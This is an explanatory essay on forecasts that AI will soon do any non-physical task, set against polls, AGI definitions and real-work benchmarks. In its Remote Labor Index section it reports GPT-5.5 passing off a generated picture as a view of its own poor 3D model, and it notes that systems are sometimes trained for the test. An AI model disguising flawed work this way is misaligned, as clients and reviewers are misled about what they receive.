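# Forecasts that AI will soon do any non-physical task, and how little people say it affects their lives now

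## The claim, the polls and the terms needed to compare them

Several heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies forecast that AI will soon be able to do any non-physical task, meaning any work a person could do using only their mind and a computer. Pollsters have found that most people expect AI to affect their lives within about five years, but that far fewer report a strong effect today.

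Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be able to do pretty much "any cognitive task that doesn't involve atoms" within three or four years at most. He was talking to Mark Penn, chairman of the marketing group Stagwell (MediaPost, *Musk To Stagwell's Penn*, 2025). In May 2026 Elon University, which has no connection with Musk, polled 1,505 US adults. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 18% of them said AI already heavily influences their daily routine, and that another 45% expected it to within five years.

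Musk made a claim about what a system can do, and the university asked people what they notice in their own lives, so the poll neither refutes him nor shows that the public is lagging behind him. Musk could be right on schedule, by January 2029, with the 18% hardly any higher, or the 18% could double while AI still failed at many non-physical tasks.

By 2026, people were also using AI that could do more than the chatbots of 2023, which answered a typed question with a few paragraphs. It is still usually built on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. But developers now connect the model to tools to make what they call an agent, which can work through a job in steps, such as searching the web, opening files, writing and running a program, checking the output and trying again. Of the LLM users Elon University polled in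 May 2026, one in five said they had built a custom agent, as did 36% of those aged 18 to 29. Some of them may be counting a chatbot with saved instructions. The poll also found that 56% of users thought AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025.

### Capability, adoption and perceived effect

Suppose a household files a tax return every spring. The work is non-physical, apart from scanning paper receipts. In February, a developer releases an AI system that can find every deduction in the scans and produce a correct return. This is a jump in what AI can do, but the household has used the same accountant for eleven years and has never heard of the system. It would hesitate to rely on the system anyway, because the tax office will hold the household, not the developer, responsible for a mistake. So the accountant does the return as usual, and if a pollster calls in April,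 the household will correctly answer that AI has not affected their lives.

Suppose instead that no developer releases a new model that year. The company behind a neighbour's tax software adds an assistant built on a two-year-old model. It fills in most of the form from last year's return, and the neighbour finishes in an evening rather than a weekend. The neighbour will tell the pollster that AI makes a real difference, even though AI can do nothing that it could not do the previous April.

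Capability here means what a system can do when given a task. Adoption means the share of people or firms that use AI at all, regardless of what the use achieves. Perceived effect is how much people say AI has changed or influences their own lives. In the example, the household's adoption and perceived effect stayed the same when capability rose, while the neighbour's both rose without any change in capability.

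Adoption can also be much higher than perceived effect. In the Elon University poll, 65% of adults had used an LLM in the week before the poll, but only 18% reported that it heavily influenced their routine. At least 47% of adults therefore used an LLM that week without reporting a heavy influence. Much of that use is presumably light, such as finding a recipe, comparing products or writing to a landlord.

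The measured adoption rate depends a lot on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked US adults how often they use AI for personal activities. In November 2025, 21% said daily, up from 15% that April, and 38% said never, down from about half. The daily figure is close to the 18% who told Elon University half a year later that AI had a heavy influence on their lives. The two groups may be largely the same sort of people, but the polls had different respondents, so the percentages can't be used to check this.

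Adoption figures are also limited because people can report only the use they recognise. AI works inside spam filters and route planners, whose users may not think about it. In early 2025, Gallup found that 36% of Americans said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% reported using at least one of six common products that contain AI. Asking people about "AI" will therefore produce very different answers from asking the same population about named products. People can also feel the effects of AI without using it. If the household in the example switched to the new system, the accountant would lose a client to AI even without having used a chatbot.

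### The vocabulary of forecasts

Musk's claim comes close to what many people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ on whether the AI must do "most" of this work or "all" of it, which is a higher bar. They also differ on whether it must match an average adult or, harder still, a good specialist in every specialism, and on whether it must be cheaper than the worker. A forecaster can move a date for AGI by years by switching definitions, without changing any belief about the technology, so a date is of little use unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

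Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Scoring AI systems on the same tasks lets researchers compare one system with another and this year's systems with last year's. A tax benchmark might consist of documents from 200 invented households and the correct return for each. The result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a system gets 99% of individual lines right on returns of 100 lines each. It scores 99% if each line is marked separately, but about 37% if any error makes the whole return a failure, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ (assuming the errors are independent, which real errors often are not). Both scores are correct, but a household deciding whether to sign without checking needs the second. It can't infer much from either score about how the system would handle documents unlike those in the test, such as a blurred receipt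 or a form from abroad.

A forecast about AI needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. Musk's forecast has a deadline, since three or four years from January 2025 is January 2028 or January 2029, but it has no such rule. Suppose that in January 2029 the best system prepares 97 of 100 tax returns correctly and a careful accountant prepares 98. The forecast doesn't settle whether that counts as a task AI can do. It also leaves open whether one system must do everything or several specialised ones will suffice, whether a human may step in when a system gets stuck, and whether "any" is meant literally, in which case a single task AI can't do would make the forecast false. Unless these questions are answered in advance, an admirer and a critic could look at the same system in 2029 and each sincerely conclude that they were right.

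The usual summary of many people's forecasts is the median, the middle forecast, with half of the group above it and half below. If five forecasters expect AGI in 2027, 2029, 2032, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2032, but the average is nearly 2045 because of the one forecast of 2090. This is the main reason to prefer medians for dates, since a few people always answer "in a century" or "never". However, the median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. It would also be 2032 if all five had said 2032, whereas these forecasts span 63 years.

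### What a poll percentage can bear

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone on it has a known chance of being chosen. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), for a survey of US adults that ran from 28 September to 4 October, describes the usual American procedure. Pew draws random addresses from the Postal Service's file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult with the next birthday in each household. Those who accept join a standing panel, from which Pew draws the sample for each survey. For this survey, Pew included extra Hispanic adults, Asian adults and people under 30 to get more precise figures for those groups, then weighted them down to their true share of the population.

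In an opt-in panel, by contrast, people sign up themselves. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) covers surveys on KnowledgePanel, a randomly recruited panel run by the polling firm Ipsos, and explains that random selection makes it possible to measure a survey's accuracy and calculate its response rate. Ipsos is praising its own product there, but the point is sound. Ipsos also gives a web device and free internet service to households that have no connection. This matters for polls about AI because people without internet access can hardly use a chatbot and can't volunteer for a web panel, so a pollster who relies on volunteers probably overstates how many people use AI.

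The margin of error says how far a result from a random sample is likely to stray from the true figure by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ gave some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. If a pollster drew fresh samples again and again, and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true figure. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

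Pew's survey had 5,062 respondents, for which the formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. Pew reports 1.6. An earlier probability-based poll, run in July 2025 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, had 1,005 respondents. The formula gives 3.1 points for that poll, while *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), published by the center, reports 3.5. The reported margins are wider because weighting makes a sample somewhat less precise than an unweighted sample of the same size.

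For a simple random sample of 1,505 people, the size of the May 2026 poll, the formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points on the 18% and 2.5 points on the 45%. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because that poll too included an oversample. Even so, sampling error cannot account for the 27-point difference.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled. In Pew's survey, 87% of the panelists contacted took part, but the response rate was 3% counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for known differences in things like age, but it may not correct for differences in temperament. If people who don't mind answering questions on a screen are also more at ease with AI, the result will be skewed toward their views, however large the sample.

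HarrisX polled 1,498 registered voters for Stagwell, Penn's company, in the same month as Penn's talk with Musk. Stagwell's *CES 2025* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is correct for a random sample of that size. But the sample was opt-in, meaning that respondents volunteered instead of being selected at random, so the poll may not be that precise.

In Stagwell's published results from the same poll, 16% of voters said that AI has a major impact on their daily life now, 41% said some impact and 43% little or none. For five years ahead, the shares were 42%, 45% and 14%. Penn told Musk that 13% of people say AI makes a difference in their lives today and that 87% expect it to in five years. The 87% matches the total for "major" and "some" impact in five years, but the same total for today is 57%. Penn may have had another poll in mind, as his 13% is not among these figures.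 If he was using this one, he compared the strongest answer for today with the two strongest for the future. When the same categories are compared, major impact rises from 16% to 42%, and major or some impact from 57% to 87%. Both increases are large, but much smaller than a rise from 13% to 87%.

Wording can change what a question is about as well as how strong it is. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of US voters, taken from 28 February to 2 March 2026, in which 53% thought AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years and 12% found it very useful in their day-to-day lives. The first question was about how "we" live, and a respondent could well expect great changes for society and few at home. The second was about usefulness, which differs from effect. A worker whose employer has brought in an AI system may find it useless and still be affected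 by it all day.

Elon University's 45% counts only people who do not feel a heavy influence yet, so it excludes the 18% who already do. Together, the two groups make up the 63% who expect a heavy influence in five years, which is the figure to compare with Stagwell's 42%. The gap might mean that expectations rose over the sixteen months between the polls. It might also exist because one poll surveyed all adults and the other registered voters, or because "heavily influences" is easier to agree to than "major impact".

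## What would count as AI doing any non-physical task

Changing a few words in a forecast can move its date by decades. The claim that "AI will do any non-physical task" leaves at least seven choices open. Even with only two options for each choice, the claim would have $2^7 = 128$ versions. As of December 2026, some of them are already true, and others may stay false for a long time.

### The choices inside the sentence

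If "any" is taken literally, a single task that AI can't do would refute the forecast, but no amount of testing could prove it, because there is always another task to try. "Most" is a much easier standard to meet, but it depends on what is counted. AI might do most kinds of task, but those tasks might take up less than half of the hours people work. Musk said "pretty much" any task, which presumably allows for a few exceptions.

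Forecasters also disagree about whom AI has to match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, an American research organisation, compares eight definitions of AGI. One, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. They scored AI systems in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among its worst areas. Another definition, "top human-expert dominating AI", requires a system to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most well-educated adults can't draft a patent or read an X-ray, so a system could meet the first standard without being able to do either.

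A job is also more than the tasks in it. For example, when a contract contains an ambiguous clause, a translator's job includes noticing the ambiguity, phoning the client, and remembering the answer for the next contract, as well as the task of translating the clause. An AI system might perfectly translate any clear text it is given and still be unable to replace the translator.

The translator's client will also care how often the system succeeds. One success in ten tries may be enough for a logo, because anyone can look at all ten and pick the good one. But a client who doesn't know the language can't tell a good translation from a bad one, so even if the system gets four contracts in five right, the client has to pay someone to check all five. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave even odds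 that AI would reach this 80% success rate by 2030 on software tasks that take a person eight hours.

Whether AI counts as doing a task also depends on how much people help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale of six levels for work on AI research and development, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that more than 90% of its work is at or above level 3, "AI collaborates". That figure is very high if collaboration counts as AI doing the work, but it doesn't show how much AI does alone. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for about 85% of the total effort, but this figure doesn't show how much they depended on people's instructions.

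The sentence doesn't specify a price either. A system that could translate the contract only at $2,000 a page would be able to do the task, but nobody would use it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. These prices alone don't determine the cost of a finished task, because one system may need many more tokens than another, and a person may have to check the result.

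An AI system may be able to do something before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability exists, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. In their view, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

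### How far the wording moves the date

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is strict on several of the choices above. It also includes physical tasks, which Musk's claim excludes, so a researcher could expect AI to do all computer work by 2030 but not expect HLMI until the 2040s, when robots can do the physical work too.

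Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how analysts turn the answers into a date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves into one. Both steps require judgement. People usually quote the year when the combined curve reaches 50%, so "HLMI in 2042" means that the researchers, taken together, think HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived by then.

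That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and almost the same in 2022. It moved earlier, to 2047, in October 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The date in that survey was 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

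In the same surveys, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answers were far later:

| Survey answers from | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance that all occupations can be automated by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This gap is very strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But Portfolio describes the question as asking when all occupations *could* be automated, so deployment should not affect the answer. The researchers who ran the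 survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and phrasing may account for part of it. Perhaps "every task" is so abstract that people think of typical tasks, whereas "every occupation" makes them think of judges, nurses and other hard cases.

A journalist could use the same survey to report either 2042 or 2098 as the year AI researchers expect machines to overtake people, so neither date is strong evidence on its own. The gap between them has at least been shrinking, and both dates have become earlier in each survey since 2022.

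The December 2024 survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers are two years old, so they predate every AI system whose results appear below.

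A looser definition gives a much earlier date. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. Doing a wide range of tasks is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task, but the definition can't explain all of the difference, because the poll was small and AI had improved a lot since December 2024.

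Even specialists sometimes match a forecast date with the wrong definition. Large language models drafted most of RAND's review, and RAND researchers checked and revised it. Its summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task. But a later chapter pairs the 2047 date with a definition from an older survey, which requires machines only to do most professions as well as a typical human. Anyone who read only that chapter would think the 2047 forecast was for something much easier.

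### Tests that use real work

Some researchers have tested AI on work that professionals do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and property managers, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. For each task, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties, so a score above 50% suggests that the AI is at least as good as the professional.

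The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. When it launched in autumn 2025, the best model won or tied against human professionals about 47% of the time. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, and the benchmark's makers later put the top model at roughly 74%. Newer models have since done the same tasks, but their work hasn't always been compared with that of human professionals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Taking fewer turns makes a system quicker, but it doesn't show whether an expert would prefer the system's work.

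AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. The freelancers had taken 28.9 hours per project on average, and the median price was $200. In one project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the AI receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three reviewers then judge whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

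GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but succeeded on only 2.5% of these freelance projects. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes the difference partly to the instructions. GDPval tasks come with detailed specifications and need little background knowledge, while freelance clients often leave things out and expect the freelancer to fill them in. The projects also require more kinds of output. A freelancer may have to deliver video, audio and a 3D model that fit together, and one corrupt file can make the whole project fail. In the first round of tests, 45.6% of failures involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved missing or unfinished parts.

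The best automation rate on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the usual polling formula would give the 41.3% a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so luck in the choice of projects couldn't explain the lead.

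Some of the rise came from changes in the test. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run. The center had also added a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. These changes are reasonable, since a business would also want to get the best results from the system. But because of them, we can't tell from the scores how much the models themselves improved.

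The center says that the automation rate is doubling every three months, which fits four doublings in a little over a year. It adds that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. One more doubling would take the rate to about 83%, and after that it could not double again. The remaining projects may be harder than those AI can already do. In the first round of tests, AI succeeded mainly at audio, images, reports and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI still struggles most with projects whose many files have to fit together, such as architectural drawings and 3D models, and that, more surprisingly, it also often fails at programming.

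A second freelancer who did all 240 projects would presumably score below 100%, because reviewers would find some of the results worse than the originals, which clients had already accepted. The 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI is only 41.3% of the way to matching a freelancer.

The automation rate also gives a rough estimate of cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. If Fable 5.2 had the same limit and spent all of it, the figure would be about $363. These are upper estimates, because many projects finish below the limit. However, they leave out the wages of whoever checks the results, and AI may succeed more often on the cheaper projects.

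Telling good results from bad takes skill. The center tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge, which it had tuned to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people passed it on 6.3%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made a poor 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture in place of a real view of the model. A reviewer had to open the model to notice, so a client who looked only at the picture would have paid for something unusable.

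Like the tax returns, OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, can be scored with partial credit or only for full completion. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model is the world's best at computer use and can take over chores such as updating customer records. An agent that updated 19 of 20 records correctly would score 95% with partial credit and zero without it.

The research organisation Epoch AI found the same difference when it tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. An employee who left out a third of what an assignment required would soon lose their job in most offices. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard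 it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

There is good evidence that AI is improving at a wide range of text-based tasks, but it doesn't cover some of the failures that optimists may expect to disappear in time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 job tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden gains confined to a narrow group of tasks. But they chose text-based tasks that a language model could attempt in principle. Such a sample would exclude transcribing music and playtesting a video game, both of which were on the Center for AI Safety's list of stubborn failures as of July.

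### Why near-perfect scores elsewhere don't settle it

AI has done far better on some tests that look much harder than furnishing a bathroom. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had corrected the problem set between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

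ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. The best AI scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that result depended on software with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it remembers. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models fairly. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

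These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat patterns from its training text, and they support forecasts of rapid progress on unfamiliar problems. But they are weak evidence about non-physical work in general, because Astra solved nearly all the mathematics problems but passed about a fifth of the freelance projects.

This is most likely because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it and has an answer that a grader can check. The bathroom client's brief doesn't specify how much furniture is too much, and no formula can settle whether the images look convincing. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers prefer benchmarks with easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train their systems for the test. Researchers also often design a benchmark to separate new AI systems from older ones, so a high score may show progress over last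 year's models without showing that AI can replace a worker.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval have a milder form of the same problem. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean AI could take over a whole profession. Someone decides what needs doing, collects the files and writes the brief before the AI begins.

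### One system under three readings

Grading Claude Fable 5.2, as it was in December 2026, against three versions of the claim shows how much the choices matter.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tasks | Most | Most | Any |
| Human standard | Average worker | Most experts | Best experts |
| Unit of work | Single task | Complete project | Whole job |
| Success | At least once | More often than not | Almost always |
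| Human help | Detailed instructions and checking | A client's brief | None |
| Cost | Any | Any | Cheaper than a person |
| Availability | In a test | On sale | On sale |

Fable 5.2 almost certainly passes the loose reading. A year earlier, GPT-5.2 had already equalled or beaten experienced professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, and an average worker is easier to match. GDPval's detailed instructions probably help the models, but the loose reading allows for them. Although GDPval covers only 44 occupations, there is no obvious reason why the missing office occupations would be so much harder that AI failed at most non-physical tasks overall.

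Whether AI already meets the middle reading is a close call. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI similarly, as a system that matches most experts in most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. Mollick had Fable 5.2 write games for a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, and it succeeded on the first try. He also asked it to launch a business. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He calls it "almost" AGI because in many tasks it still falls well behind people in important respects.

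The Remote Labor Index supports that "almost". Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of projects, and even the top of the margin of error is below half. So it doesn't meet the middle reading, but the result depends on the mix of projects. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. If more of the projects were the kinds AI handles best, Fable 5.2 might meet the middle reading without any improvement. AI might also meet it within months if the recent trend continues.

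On the strict reading, Fable 5.2 clearly fails, because one failed task is enough. It failed on 58.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. Even an AI system that passed all 240 projects in the index might not meet the strict reading, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

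## The dates AI leaders now give

As of 4 December 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies had outstanding forecasts with deadlines from January 2027 to July 2031. Most of them were predicting different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate, while OpenAI, under Sam Altman, has set a target date for AI that can do the work of one profession, AI research.

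The table shows the latest date each forecast allows, so "two to three years" counts as three. It includes three people who doubt the early dates. Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founders, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the industry's claims.

| Speaker and date | What AI will do | Confidence | Latest date |
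|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), January 2025 | "Any cognitive task that doesn't involve atoms" | "Pretty much" any | January 2029 |
| Musk, January 2026 | One system is smarter than any person | Could be 2026, at the latest 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Musk, July 2026 | Any task better than a person | Reports differ | July 2031 |
| Musk, August 2026 | "Anything digital" at "a superhuman level" | "Will" | End of 2027 |
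| Musk, September 2026 | Outperform people in all fields | 2027, at the latest 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Match Nobel laureates in most fields | Expects it | Early 2027 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2026, essay | "Powerful AI" | Could be 1–2 years, or "considerably further out" | None |
| Amodei, January 2026, Davos | All software developers' work, then "Nobel-level" research | No hedge reported | January 2027, then January 2028 |
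| Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | "Likely", if the trend continues | June 2028 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), September 2025 | "Things that we ourselves cannot do" | "Very surprised" if not | 2030 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Larger research projects without supervision | A target | March 2028 |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), February 2026 | Most professional tasks | Expects it | August 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), October 2026 | Everything the human mind can do | "It's soon" | October 2029 |
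| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), late 2026 | AGI | 65% | 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | About 2035 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2026 | Human-level AI from language models alone | Never | None |
| Gary Marcus, September 2026 | Doubts Musk's August forecast | Offered a $1 million bet | End of 2027 |

### Similar dates for different achievements

Musk's August forecast is the boldest. Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, had joked that people were running out of things AI couldn't do. Musk replied on X that by the end of 2027, AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*). In January 2025, he had said only that AI would be able to do pretty much any such task by January 2029, which was a lower standard with a deadline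 about a year later.

The next day he spoke by video to a G20 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, in *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026), reports him saying that AI would do all digital work independently by the end of 2027. He also said that, as early as that year, it might program as well as Stockfish plays chess. Stockfish reliably beats the best human chess players, so Musk was saying that human programmers would have no chance of competing.

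The words "superhuman" and "independently" bring this forecast close to the strict reading of the claim. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 still failed most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which left developers about thirteen months to build a system that beats people at all of them.

In July, Musk had given a much later date. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* reports that he told *The Economist* AI would do any task better than a person within five years. If "any task" includes physical work, the July and August forecasts are compatible, since AI could master computer work by 2027 and robots could catch up by 2031.

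In a third forecast, from September, Musk expected AI to surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*; Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had suggested that science would depend more and more on computing. Musk may therefore have meant all fields of science, which would again exclude physical work such as plumbing.

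*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most detailed definition. It describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and writing. Such a model can do whatever a person can do remotely, including giving instructions to people and directing experiments. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

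A single brilliant but slow system could therefore fit Musk's description and still fall short of powerful AI. But Amodei requires superiority only in "most" fields, while Musk says "anything". Amodei's definition is detailed but still leaves some doubt, because it also requires the model to exceed the most capable people at the full range of remote work. An AI that won a Nobel Prize in chemistry but drew bad floor plans would meet the first condition but not the second.

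OpenAI's target is narrower. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aims for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI says it has reached the first goal, by its own measurements. Pachocki described the second as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Such a system might be unable to design a bathroom or edit a video, so OpenAI could hit its target without AI being able to do most non-physical tasks.

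Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that once AI can do AI research, it will speed up its own development so much that it soon matches the best human experts in every field. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects this by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. If he is right, OpenAI's target for automating AI research also implies a forecast for all other professions.

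*Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Taken literally, this is a low standard, because the chess engine Stockfish already does something that we can't. Altman presumably meant much more, and he gave scientific discoveries beyond human reach as an example. But a model could make such discoveries and still fail at ordinary office work, so his forecast doesn't imply Musk's.

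Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would handle most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. His forecast may already have come true on GDPval, where tasks come with detailed instructions. The Remote Labor Index uses vaguer briefs, and AI's score there would have to rise from 41.3% to a level that counts as "most" by August 2027.

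Two co-founders of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind have given similar dates for AGI but may mean different things by it. In January, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, defined it as having "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. In earlier interviews, Shane Legg, who leads the laboratory's work on AGI, used "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the sort of thinking people typically can. Most people can't do what the greatest scientists and artists can, so AI could meet Legg's standard years before Hassabis's.

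Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test that Hassabis has proposed. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Passing would be very strong evidence of originality, but failure would be harder to interpret. There is far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the system might not have had enough to learn from.

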